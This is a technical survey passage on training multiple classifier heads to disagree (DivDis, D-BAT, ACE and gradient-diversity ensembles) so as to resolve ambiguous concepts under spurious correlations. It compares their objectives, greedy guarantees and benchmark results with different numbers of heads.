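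An architecture's inductive bias works somewhat like a prior over hypotheses, but training samples from it rather than trying the hypotheses in order. If each independent training run has a 1 per cent chance of producing the intended concept, a developer needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A procedure that tried hypotheses in order of probability, without repeats, would need at most 100 tries. Diversification can in principle avoid repeats, but the saving is modest if the intended concept has a very low probability under the network's bias.

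Every favourable bound here depends on a restriction or a ranking, and the source data cannot confirm that either is right. With the captioned faces, a developer who assumes the concept is a single feature needs only two heads, one for expressions and one for captions. If the designers meant "smiling and captioned HAPPY", and the four combinations of expression and caption are equally common in the target data, each head is wrong on a quarter of the photographs.

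## Should heads be trained together or one after another?

Training heads one after another would suit a developer who does not know how many hypotheses matter. The developer could keep adding heads, each different from the earlier ones, until a person recognised the intended concept. Joint training requires choosing the number of heads in advance, but the heads can all adjust to one another, so none has to build on an earlier head's mistakes. Researchers have tried both approaches, using various measures of the difference between heads. The choice of measure seems to affect the result more than the order of training does.

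### Three training objectives

DivDis trains all its heads at once. Lee and colleagues minimise the sum

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ<ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

Here L(fᵢ) is the average penalty of head i on the source data, and the developer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The middle term adds up the *mutual information* between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answers on the target data help in predicting the other's:

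I(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b))].

The sum covers every combination of answers a and b. Here p(a, b) is the share of target examples on which head i answers a and head j answers b, pᵢ(a) is the share on which head i answers a, and pⱼ(b) is the share on which head j answers b. Suppose two heads each answer "yes" to half of the target photographs. If they agree on half of the photographs, I is zero. If they always agree or never agree, I is one bit, because each head's answer then determines the other's.

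A head that gives the same answer to every target photograph has zero mutual information with all the others, so training could minimise mutual information by producing such a head, even though it would be useless. The optional term R(fᵢ) discourages this by penalising a head whose share of "yes" answers is far from a preset value, usually the share in the source data.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a sequential method called D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). Each of its heads is a whole separate network. The first learns from the source data in the ordinary way. Each later head hₘ then minimises

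L(hₘ) + α × (the average of A(hᵢ, hₘ) over all earlier heads hᵢ),

where α is a weight and A measures agreement on the target data. For a single target example,

A(hᵢ, hₘ) = −log [pᵢ(yes) pₘ(no) + pᵢ(no) pₘ(yes)].

The bracket is the probability that the two heads would give different answers if each sampled an answer from its own probabilities. If both heads give "happy" a probability of 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71 (using natural logarithms). If the second head lowers its probability to 0.1, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

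Pagliardini and colleagues derive this from a worst-case argument. They want every rule that fits the training data to be close to some head. The rule that the first head covers worst is the one that disagrees with it most on the target data, so they train the second head to be that rule.

ACE trains its heads together, but pushes them apart only on selected target examples. For F heads, a *disagreement group* is a pattern of yes-or-no answers in which at least two heads differ. With two heads the groups are (no, yes) and (yes, no). At each training step, the algorithm multiplies the heads' probabilities to estimate how likely each target example is to belong to each group. It then takes the k_g examples that score highest for group g and trains every head towards its own answer in that pattern. The penalty on the target data is

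Σ_g (λ_g / k_g) Σₓ Σⱼ −log pⱼ(g, x),

where x runs over the selected examples, pⱼ(g, x) is the probability that head j gives its assigned answer to x, and λ_g is a weight.

The developer sets the quota k_g by choosing a lower bound on the mix rate. By default, Daniels and colleagues divide this bound equally among the groups, multiply by the number of target examples and round down. They raise the bound gradually from zero during training. If two heads initially differ slightly more on unsmiling faces captioned HAPPY than on other faces, training enlarges that difference and leaves the heads free to agree elsewhere. Daniels and colleagues expect the heads' dividing lines to settle in the gaps between clusters of examples, and they assume that human concepts tend to divide the data there too.

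### How much should two heads disagree?

DivDis minimises mutual information between heads, so it penalises heads that make opposite predictions as heavily as identical ones. Under D-BAT, opposite predictions are ideal, and Pagliardini and colleagues therefore call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure".

They demonstrate this on the task in which the source data fill the top-left and bottom-right quarters of a square. They fix the first head as a horizontal line and take target points only from the other two quarters, where a horizontal and a vertical line give opposite answers. The most different second head is then the vertical line, the other natural feature. The second head that has the least mutual information with the first is instead a diagonal line, which mixes the two features.

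This result depends on leaving the source quarters out of the target data. Benoit and colleagues prove that it reverses when the target data cover all four quarters equally. Independence then selects the vertical line, while maximum disagreement selects the reverse of the first head everywhere, even in the source quarters, where this contradicts the labels. D-BAT's penalty grows without limit as two agreeing heads become more confident, so even a few target points that resemble the source data can outweigh the source labels. The proof assumes completely confident heads, but Benoit and colleagues saw the same behaviour in trained classifiers when α was large. Pagliardini and colleagues used α as small as one millionth on some image datasets.

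Daniels and colleagues generalise the point for two heads by working out when the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible penalty:

| Method | When the correct pair achieves the lowest penalty |
|---|---|
| D-BAT | The concepts disagree on every target example (mix rate 1) |
| DivDis | The concepts are independent on the target data (mix rate 0.5 if each says "yes" half the time) |
| ACE | No group's quota is larger than the number of target examples that belong to it |

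If captions and expressions conflict in 10 per cent of the target photographs, D-BAT penalises the correct pair, and so does DivDis if each feature is present half the time. ACE does not, as long as the developer sets the quotas low enough. To choose the bound, Daniels and colleagues suggest training with several values and keeping the highest that does not noticeably worsen held-out loss. They admit that their threshold for "noticeably" is somewhat ad hoc.

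The order of training does not explain this sensitivity. Benoit and colleagues built DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that trains heads one after another, and tested it on images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck. DivDis and DivDis-Seq both did best at a mix rate of 0.5, while D-BAT did best at 1.

### What each order can lose

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training D-BAT's heads jointly, with some success, but the training was unstable. They advise against it because it can miss the solution that ordinary training would find. In one small test, a single vertical line separated the two classes, while separating them by height required a more complicated boundary. Sequential training found the vertical line first and a complicated alternative second. Joint training found two different boundaries, both more complicated than the vertical line. Missing the simple boundary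 is a problem because the simplest feature is sometimes the intended one.

Joint training may be less risky with ACE. Daniels and colleagues report that it is stable because each head learns from fixed yes-or-no labels on the selected examples, not from another head's changing probabilities.

They also criticize sequential training for depending on the first head to learn one clean concept. Imagine four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with labels only for the top-left and bottom-right clusters. The line farthest from both labelled clusters is a diagonal that cuts each unlabelled cluster in half. A first head that learns this line represents neither the horizontal nor the vertical feature, so a second head trained to disagree with it has no clean concept to differ from.

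Some evidence suggests that sequential training works best when ordinary training strongly favours a single feature. On a version of Waterbirds whose source data includes the usual exceptions, birds on mismatched backgrounds, Daniels and colleagues raised D-BAT's accuracy at recognising birds from 60.2 to 89.6 per cent by giving one head the correct background labels. They suggest that the first head had otherwise learned a muddled version of the background. Those labels are extra information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training order.

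Sequential training as D-BAT does it also takes more compute, because every head is a full network. Benoit and colleagues judged that training 64 of them would take a prohibitive amount. DivDis needs less because its heads share a body, and Lee and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one. A developer could also freeze a shared body and add small heads one at a time, but a body trained only for the first head might lack the features that later heads need.

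### The cost of more heads

K heads form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 1 for two heads, 45 for ten and 2,016 for 64. Computing the penalty for 2,016 pairs is easy because each comparison involves only a small table of probabilities. But Lee and colleagues' published code sums the mutual information over all pairs and divides by K². If λ₁ stays the same, the weight on each pair falls from 1/4 with two heads to 1/4,096 with 64, so two heads can become near-copies with little effect on the total.

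Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis scales poorly to large numbers of heads. Their preliminary investigation suggests that, with more than about eight heads, training fails to reduce the diversity penalty properly because the penalty is averaged over pairs of heads. They propose penalising the largest value among the pairs instead, so that the penalty would act on the two most similar heads.

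D-BAT has a further problem with yes-or-no labels, because three heads cannot all give different answers to the same question. If a of the K heads answer "yes" to an example, then a(K − a) pairs disagree on it. For even K this is largest when the heads split equally, which gives K²/4 disagreeing pairs. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives a ceiling on the average disagreement:

(K²/4) / (K(K − 1)/2) = K / (2(K − 1)).

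The ceiling is 100 per cent for two heads, 67 per cent for four, 56 per cent for ten and 51 per cent for 64. Even 64 heads could reach it while representing only two hypotheses, if half of them used one rule and the other half used its reverse.

The logarithm in D-BAT's penalty discourages confident copies, but it can also push a third head toward being unsure. Suppose the first two heads give confident and opposite answers to a target example, and the third gives "yes" a probability of q. Its two penalties are −log(1 − q) and −log q, which add up to −log[q(1 − q)]. The sum is smallest at q = 0.5, where the third head is completely unsure and adds no new hypothesis. The same holds if the first two heads are less confident, as long as their probabilities for "yes" add up to 1.

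ACE has 2^F − 2 disagreement groups for F heads, because it excludes only the all-yes and all-no patterns. If the groups share the quota equally, adding heads soon leaves too few examples for each group. The table shows how many examples each group receives. The last two columns use batches of 64 target examples, as in Daniels and colleagues' image and text experiments, where the algorithm makes a new selection from each batch.

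| Heads | Groups | 1,000 examples, bound 0.5 | 64 examples, bound 0.5 | 64 examples, bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 250 | 16 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 83 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 254 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the quotas round down to zero, nothing trains the heads to differ. Larger batches help only a little, since each additional head roughly doubles the number of groups.

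Equal quotas also require every pattern of disagreement to occur in the target data. Consider four heads for the captioned faces, one for each of the rules "expression", "caption", "both" and "either". There are 14 possible disagreement groups, but the two kinds of conflicting photograph can produce only two of them. If the other 12 groups have non-zero quotas, ACE penalises the correct set of heads for leaving them empty.

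Daniels and colleagues have a variant without fixed shares, called the group-aggregated loss. It ranks every example-group pair by probability and selects the highest-ranked, whichever groups they come from. With ten heads, 1,000 target examples and a bound of 0.5, it would select 500 of 1,022,000 pairs. They use it for datasets where one kind of conflict is much more common than the other, including a collection of celebrity photographs with a ratio of 49 to 1.

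This variant solves the rounding problem, but it no longer requires every head to be different. With three heads, two could be identical expression detectors while the third read captions. Every conflicting photograph would then belong to some disagreement group, and the penalty could reach zero. This problem does not arise in Daniels and colleagues' experiments because they all use two heads, and two heads that disagree cannot be copies of each other. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how either form of ACE behaves with more than two heads.

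### Greedy selection with three features

A *greedy* method adds heads one at a time, choosing each as the best addition to the existing heads without revising earlier choices. D-BAT is greedy, and Pagliardini and colleagues prove that it chooses the second head correctly in a simple case. In this case, colour and shape both match the label throughout the source data but conflict in every target example. If the first head has learned colour, the second head that minimises D-BAT's objective relies entirely on shape.

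The proof works because there are only two features, so when colour and shape conflict, reversing the colour rule gives exactly the shape rule. This is no longer true with three features.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be yes-or-no features that all match the label in the source data. The 64 rules that fit this data can differ only on the six mixed patterns, where some features are present and others absent. Suppose the first head is x₁. The table compares it with three other rules, using 1 for present and 0 for absent. "Odd number" is three-way parity, which outputs "yes" when one or three features are present.

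| Pattern (x₁, x₂, x₃) | x₁ | Reversed x₁ | x₂ | Odd number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Differences from x₁ | 0 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The consistent rule that differs most from the first head's reverses x₁ on all six mixed patterns, while still answering "yes" when all three features are present and "no" when all are absent. A developer would probably not want this rule. A network could implement it by detecting whether an image looks like the source data and reversing the first head's answer if it does not. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure, saying that their method does not produce diverse features when telling source from target data is easier than learning a new feature.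 They found that large networks can tell the two apart more readily, and gave those networks a smaller α.

The third choice is even worse, because the first two heads, x₁ and its reversal, give opposite answers on all six mixed patterns. Any third rule therefore disagrees with exactly one of them on each pattern, for a total of six disagreements. If the developer only counts disagreements, x₂, x₃, parity and even another copy of x₁ are all equally good.

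Requiring independence gives more guidance but does not settle which rules the heads learn. Suppose all eight patterns are equally common in the target data. Of the 64 rules, 15 are independent of x₁. Nine of these, including x₂, x₃ and parity, also output "yes" exactly half the time, as DivDis's extra term would encourage. If the second head learns x₂, four balanced rules are independent of both heads, again including x₃ and parity. If the third head then learns x₃, parity is the only possible fourth head, and no fifth is possible.

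The nine do not include the majority vote, although a developer could easily want it. The majority vote agrees with x₁ on six of the eight patterns, so it is not independent of x₁. Pressure for independence therefore penalises many sensible rules that combine features, and it does not favour a single feature over three-way parity. If the heads learn x₁, x₂ and x₃, that is because the network's inductive bias favours single features over parity.

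ACE leaves a similar choice open. With three heads, equal quotas and a mix-rate bound of 0.75, the penalty is zero only if each of the six mixed patterns produces a different one of the six disagreement groups. There are 6! = 720 ways to match them, or 120 sets of three rules if we ignore the order of the heads. One of these sets is x₁, x₂ and x₃. Small differences between the heads early in training determine which set the algorithm moves towards.

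### Do the guarantees for greedy methods apply?

Two well-known guarantees for greedy methods might seem to support training heads one after another. Both compare the greedy result with the best that any set of K heads could achieve.

*Farthest-first traversal* picks any rule as the first head, then repeatedly adds the rule farthest from its nearest head. After K heads, the greatest distance from any rule to its nearest head is at most twice the smallest that any K heads could achieve.

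The proof uses the K heads and the remaining rule at distance R. Any two of these K + 1 rules are at least R apart, because the method always chose the farthest remaining rule as the next head, and the distance to that rule never increases as heads are added. For any other set of K heads, at least two of the K + 1 rules must share a nearest head. Those two rules are at least R apart, so one of them must be at least R/2 from that head.

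With three features, farthest-first traversal also begins with x₁ and its reversal. The third head must differ from each of them on three mixed patterns, and 20 rules do. Neither x₂ nor x₃ is among them, because each differs from the reversal of x₁ on only two patterns. They cannot be the fourth head either, because reversing the third head on the mixed patterns gives a rule that differs from all three earlier heads on at least three patterns.

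If the method does choose that reversal, every one of the 64 rules is within two patterns of some head. No four heads could bring every rule within one pattern, because each head has only seven rules that close, so four heads would cover at most 28. The greedy method has therefore found an optimal set in this case, and its guarantee holds. But its best head for x₂ may still be wrong on a third of the mixed patterns, because four heads are too few when all 64 rules count equally.

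D-BAT meets only some of the conditions for this guarantee. The share of target examples on which two rules differ is a proper distance, and an ideal second D-BAT head is the consistent rule farthest from the first. From the third head onwards, D-BAT averages agreement over all the earlier heads, while farthest-first traversal considers only the nearest one. The guarantee also requires each step to find the farthest rule, or come close. If every chosen rule were at least a fraction c of the farthest rule's distance away, the factor of two would become 2/c. No such c is known for gradient descent on a large network, because nobody knows how far away the farthest consistent rule is.

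The conditions fail more clearly for DivDis and ACE. Both normally train all their heads at once, so they are not greedy. DivDis-Seq is greedy, but it minimizes mutual information instead of maximizing distance. These objectives differ because a rule and its reverse are as far apart as possible but have high mutual information.

The other guarantee is for coverage at a fixed tolerance. Suppose the developer gives each hypothesis a weight, such as its probability of being the intended concept. At each step, the greedy method adds the head that covers the most uncovered weight. After K heads, it has covered at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the weight that the best K heads could cover.

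To see why, let the shortfall be the weight that the best K heads would cover minus the weight covered so far. Adding all K of those heads would remove the whole shortfall, so at least one of them would remove at least 1/K of it on its own. The greedy choice removes at least as much, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the shortfall. After K steps, at most (1 − 1/K)^K of the original shortfall remains, which is less than 1/e of it.

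The argument relies on coverage being *submodular*, which means it has diminishing returns, so a head never adds more coverage to a larger set than it would to a smaller one. Total disagreement is not submodular. Once x₁ and its reversal are in the set, a second copy of the reversal adds six more disagreements with x₁ but no coverage. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore does not apply to a method that maximises total disagreement.

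A developer who wanted that guarantee would need a list of hypotheses, a weight for each, and a way to find the head that covers the most. This is realistic for the decision trees that researchers can list completely. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ had equal weight and every other rule had none, the greedy method with a tolerance of zero would choose exactly those three features. But if all 64 rules had equal weight, every possible first head would cover the same number of them, and the method would not favor a feature over parity.

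Training a neural network doesn't produce a list of the hypotheses that fit the data, or their weights, so a developer cannot calculate how much weight a new head would add. In line with a suggestion by Benoit and colleagues, penalising each new head for its agreement with the most similar earlier head would bring sequential training closer to farthest-first traversal. But on the three-feature task, a perfect optimiser would still choose the reversed rule before x₂.

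## What happens when more heads are trained?

Training more than two heads has brought little or no improvement on the standard benchmarks, but it has helped on images built to contain four competing features. Most published results come from two heads trained on data with two competing features, so they are only indirect evidence of what more heads would do.

### Two heads for two features

DivDis works well with more heads on toy tasks. Besides the 20 linear heads that spanned the consistent lines in a square, Lee and colleagues trained two, three and five heads on a version of the task with three input coordinates, and measured how closely each head's output followed each coordinate. Independently trained classifiers used a roughly equal mix of all three coordinates, while each DivDis head came much closer to relying on a single one.

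The main results on photographs and text all use two heads. The table gives *worst-group accuracy*, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of label and unintended feature where it does worst. The spurious correlation is complete in every task. The third column gives the best score among ordinary training and two established methods for handling spurious correlations.

| Task (unintended feature) | Guessing | Best single classifier | DivDis, two heads |
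|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 50.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open or closed mouth (lipstick) | 50.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive or not (smile) | 50.0% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another (negation words) | 33.3% | 40.5% | 71.5% |

The gain was much smaller on the chest X-rays, where the ambiguity occurred naturally. For patients without a drain, Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung above a random patient without one. Ordinary training scored 0.717 and DivDis scored 0.737.

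Daniels and colleagues also used two heads throughout, on six image and text datasets with two correlated concepts each. They tested mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and measured how much each method improved on ordinary training, averaged over both concepts. When they set ACE's assumed minimum mix rate to 0.1, it beat the other methods at a true rate of 0.1. When they raised the minimum to 0.5, it beat them at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis had its best results at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as expected from their objectives.

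Scoring both concepts measures coverage better than scoring the intended one alone. On the original Waterbirds, where some source photographs break the correlation, ACE with the higher bound recognised birds about as well as DivDis did (92.8 against 91.0 per cent), but it was much better at recognising backgrounds (90.7 against 72.9 per cent). A developer who wanted a background classifier would have been much better off with ACE, but could not have known this from the bird scores.

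These experiments show that two heads can separate two conspicuous concepts. They don't test what happens as the number of hypotheses grows, because the number of planted concepts never changes.

### From two heads to five, and then to 64

Benoit and colleagues varied the number of heads on Waterbirds with complete correlation and on Office-Home, where classifiers trained on product photographs and clip art had to recognise the same kinds of object in everyday photographs. They had already tried D-BAT and DivDis with ten combinations of architecture and *pretraining*, the earlier training that gives a network its starting weights. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best combination and tested whether more heads would make it perform as well as the best one.

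The table shows the accuracy of the best head, averaged over three runs. For Waterbirds this is worst-group accuracy.

| Heads | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 49.4% | 61.9% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 57.1% | 51.7% | 62.6% | 54.6% |
| 4 | 57.1% | 49.6% | 62.6% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 48.4% | 62.6% | 53.1% |

The researchers used the true test labels to choose the best head, which is called *oracle* selection. A developer with a few labels could do no better. Poor selection therefore can't explain the flat scores, so the heads themselves must have failed to improve.

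D-BAT's best score on Waterbirds stayed at 57.1 per cent, which came from its second head. The third, fourth and fifth heads scored 45.0, 45.5 and 44.5 per cent. D-BAT leaves earlier heads unchanged when it adds a new one, so its best score cannot fall. On Office-Home, the later heads scored between 60.8 and 62.6 per cent, while the first head, an ordinary classifier, had already scored 61.2.

DivDis trains a new set of heads each time the number of heads changes, so its best score can rise or fall as more are used. Its largest gain was 2.3 points, from two heads to three on Waterbirds. That is well within the noise, since the standard deviation across the two-head runs was 10.3 points.

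Benoit and colleagues also trained DivDis with up to 64 heads on Waterbirds, using a different pretrained network. The best head got worse as the number of heads grew, which they suspected was due to the averaged diversity penalty.

### Pretraining and target data matter more

The choice of pretrained network made far more difference than the number of heads. The next table shows some of the combinations that Benoit and colleagues tried with two heads. ResNet-50 is a standard image network, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer for images. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining on images without using their labels. The D-BAT figures are for its second head.

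| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 15.0% | 25.0% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 36.1% | 49.4% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, labelled images | 57.2% | 22.7% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

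For DivDis on Waterbirds, the second-best combination scored 21 points lower than the best. The best network for one dataset can also be a poor choice for another. The transformer pretrained on labelled images gave DivDis its highest score on Office-Home but one of its lowest on Waterbirds. Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image classifiers, also did not predict which network would work best. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy but came first in none of the four columns.

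The 70.5 per cent for DivDis is well below the 82.4 per cent that Lee and colleagues reported with the same kind of pretrained network. Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and switched off the random image alterations that DivDis normally applies during training, which may explain the difference. Both scores are far above the score with three extra heads from the weaker starting point.

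On Office-Home, diversification added little. With the best network, D-BAT's first head, which had only ordinary training from good starting weights, scored 75.9 per cent, and its second head scored 79.2.

The mix rate of the target data also affects accuracy. On images that pair a handwritten digit with a car or truck, accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix rate moved away from the value that suits a method best. Benoit and colleagues tried to recover the loss by adding heads and by changing the weight on the diversity penalty, but neither was enough. The drop was smaller on a large collection of celebrity photographs, where hair colour was the intended concept and gender the unintended one. The table shows average accuracy on these photographs for D-BAT and DivDis-Seq, the sequential version of DivDis.

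| Mix rate of the target data | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method peaks where the theory predicts, but the differences are only one or two points at mix rates above zero. At zero, hair colour and gender are perfectly correlated, so there are no examples on which the heads could disagree.

Benoit and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three hypotheses fit the source data. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two groups of five and made this the intended labelling. They added two other labellings that do not match human categories. One is easy for a simple fully connected network to learn, and the other is easy for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The source data included only images on which all three labellings agreed. In the target data, the intended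 labelling always disagreed with one of the other two and agreed with the second on half of the images. The table shows D-BAT's accuracy with two heads.

| Rival that the intended labelling always contradicts | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network favours | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The one ResNet-18 favours | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first head learns whichever labelling its network favours, and the second head learns to disagree with it. The second head therefore learns the intended labelling only if that labelling disagrees with the first head's everywhere. Otherwise it does little better than guessing. A third D-BAT head would probably not have fixed these failures, because disagreement can't guide it once the first two heads disagree on every target image.

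### Four features to find

Extra heads can help more when the data contain more features. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained large sets of models to fit the same data in different ways. Lee and colleagues reused that study's test images, collages of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Each tile shows one of two classes, and in the source data all four tiles match the label. In each of the four test sets, the label follows a single tile while the other three vary at random.

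The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each tile, with an oracle again choosing the model. The "gradient method" is the 2021 method, which trains a separate network for each hypothesis. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
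| Gradient method, 8 networks | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient method, 16 networks | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Training four heads instead of two improved DivDis on every tile, including by 8.6 points for house numbers. Lee and colleagues conclude that using the right number of heads is crucial. But even four heads did not recover all four concepts. The best vehicle classifier beat guessing by only 3.4 points out of a possible 18.7. With larger images, four heads did better than two on three of the tiles, and vehicles again stayed close to chance.

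The gradient method measures difference in another way. A model's *input gradient* at an image lists how much its output would change if each pixel changed slightly, so it shows which pixels the model is using. For two models with gradients g₁ and g₂, one version of the penalty is

cos²(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂)² / [(g₁ · g₁)(g₂ · g₂)].

The penalty is 1 if the two models' gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are perpendicular. It needs no target data because it compares the models on source images. But an image has far more pixels than meaningful features, so two models can keep the penalty low by using different pixels of the same handwritten digit. A developer may therefore need to train a great many models before one of them uses the house number.

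Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, addressed this with a second penalty. They used unlabelled collages to estimate the directions in which real images vary, and penalised any part of a gradient outside those directions. Changing one isolated pixel moves an image mostly outside them, while changing one digit to another stays within them. They also tried a final stage that removes both penalties and trains each model further on the parts of the image it uses most.

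The table shows their results on the collages. Each score is the best model's accuracy on each tile, averaged over the four tiles. Their networks and upper bound differ from those of Lee and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

| Method | Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Cosine penalty alone | 8 | 63.0% |
| Cosine penalty alone | 1,024 | 71.9% |
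| 2021 gradient penalty | 8 | 64.2% |
| 2021 gradient penalty | 128 | 79.2% |
| Both 2022 penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| Both 2022 penalties and further training | 8 | 84.8% |
| Upper bound | – | 85.5% |

With the 2021 penalty, increasing the number of models from 8 to 128 added 15 points. A better objective added 12 points with the same number of models, and the further training brought eight models to within a point of the upper bound. The number of models a developer needs therefore depends heavily on the training objective as well as the data.

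Teney and colleagues found that 4 to 24 models worked well, with larger sets learning finer details of the tiles. The method broke down above 24, as they had expected, because they estimated that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, and a 24-dimensional space has room for only 24 mutually perpendicular gradients. This limit comes from using perpendicular gradients to measure difference, and is not a limit on the number of hypotheses. With three yes-or-no features, for example, there are only three perpendicular directions for the 64 rules that fit.

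They also tested the method on Camelyon17, where a classifier must detect tumours in tissue images from hospitals it has not seen. They kept the body of an existing network fixed and trained only new linear classifiers on top, so these models are much like heads. Ordinary training reached 68.4 per cent on the test hospital. With the perpendicularity penalty, the best classifier reached 74.6 per cent, and restricting the gradients to realistic directions raised this to 81.6 per cent. Further training and combining the best classifiers into one raised it to 82.5 per cent.

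On this dataset, accuracy improved with more classifiers until there were around 10 to 14, close to the 12 directions of variation that Teney and colleagues estimated for the data. The best classifier for one unseen hospital was usually not the best for another, so a larger set had some value.

DivDis reached 90.4 per cent on Camelyon17 with only two heads, which shows that two classifiers from one method can outperform a dozen from another. But DivDis also used a large unlabelled set of slides from an unseen hospital, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of heads.

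### Fifty models on ImageNet

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) compares 5 models with 50 on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The method uses a penalty like D-BAT's but needs no target data. It encourages models to disagree on the training images that are hardest for the group. Each training step compares one random pair of models, so the number of comparisons does not grow with the number of models. All the models share the same frozen body, and only each model's last two layers are trained.

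They tested the models on unusual photographs that often fool classifiers (ImageNet-A), on drawings and other artistic versions of the objects (ImageNet-R), and on corrupted images. For each test, they scored the best single model, chosen by an oracle, and the average of all the models' outputs.

| Test images | Best of 5 | Best of 50 | Average of 5 | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 85.1% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 83.6% |
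| ImageNet-A | 38.3% | 39.0% | 43.0% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.3% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 53.8% |
| Mild corruption | 77.2% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Severe corruption | 40.4% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 39.3% |

Training 50 models instead of 5 improved the best single model by less than a point on two tests and made it worse on the others. The best of the 50 was barely better than an ordinarily trained model, which scores 37.9 per cent on ImageNet-A and 44.7 per cent on ImageNet-R. The average improved much more, by 7.6 points on ImageNet-A and 5.1 on ImageNet-R.

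The averaged result is a success for a developer who wants one good classifier and does not need to choose between meanings. It does not help with concept extrapolation as described so far, in which a person picks one head and discards the rest. Averaging an expression detector with a caption reader, for example, would leave the captioned faces ambiguous. ImageNet also has no alternative labeling deliberately built in to compete with the intended one, so these scores measure robustness to unusual images and do not directly measure coverage.

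### Useless heads, or heads that fail to differ?

In Benoit and colleagues' experiment, training three more heads did not produce a better bird classifier, although there was plenty of room for one. The best bird classifiers scored 57.1 and 49.4 per cent, and the same methods reached 67.7 and 70.5 per cent with better pretraining. The flat scores would be unsurprising if one head already classified by bird and another by background, because Waterbirds has no third planted feature to learn, but the heads had not reached that point.

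The training objectives are a more likely cause, at least in part. On the collages, eight networks trained with the cosine penalty alone did hardly better than ordinary training, while eight trained with both 2022 penalties did much better. On Waterbirds, the later D-BAT heads scored about 45 per cent, between the first head (33.1 per cent) and the second (57.1 per cent). A compromise between the first two heads could produce such a score, although accuracy alone cannot show what a head has learned.

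Rubinstein and colleagues measured diversity more directly by counting how many different answers five models gave to the same image. On mildly corrupted ImageNet images, independently trained models gave 1.09 different answers on average. Models trained with the original D-BAT penalty gave 1.04, so the penalty did not make them more diverse. At one setting, models trained with the new method gave 5.00, the maximum, but they also did so on ordinary photographs. Since at most one of five different answers can be right, at least 80 per cent of their answers on the ordinary photographs must have been wrong. These models differed because they no longer fitted the task, so they are useless as hypotheses that fit the training data.

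DivDis probably gets worse as the number of heads rises towards 64 because optimisation is poor with many heads. This is a weaker explanation for the flat scores between two and five heads, because the optimisation problem seems to start above eight.

The heads may have differed in ways that were easy for the network to learn but were not what the designers intended. Benoit and colleagues tested how natural a head's labelling is for a network by training two new networks on it from different random starting points. The *agreement score* is the share of unseen images on which the two new networks give the same answer. On CIFAR-10, random labels for the target images scored 0.63 and the intended labelling scored 0.83. The labellings that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so networks learned them about as consistently as the intended one, even though the labellings were only 60.1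 and 57.3 per cent accurate.

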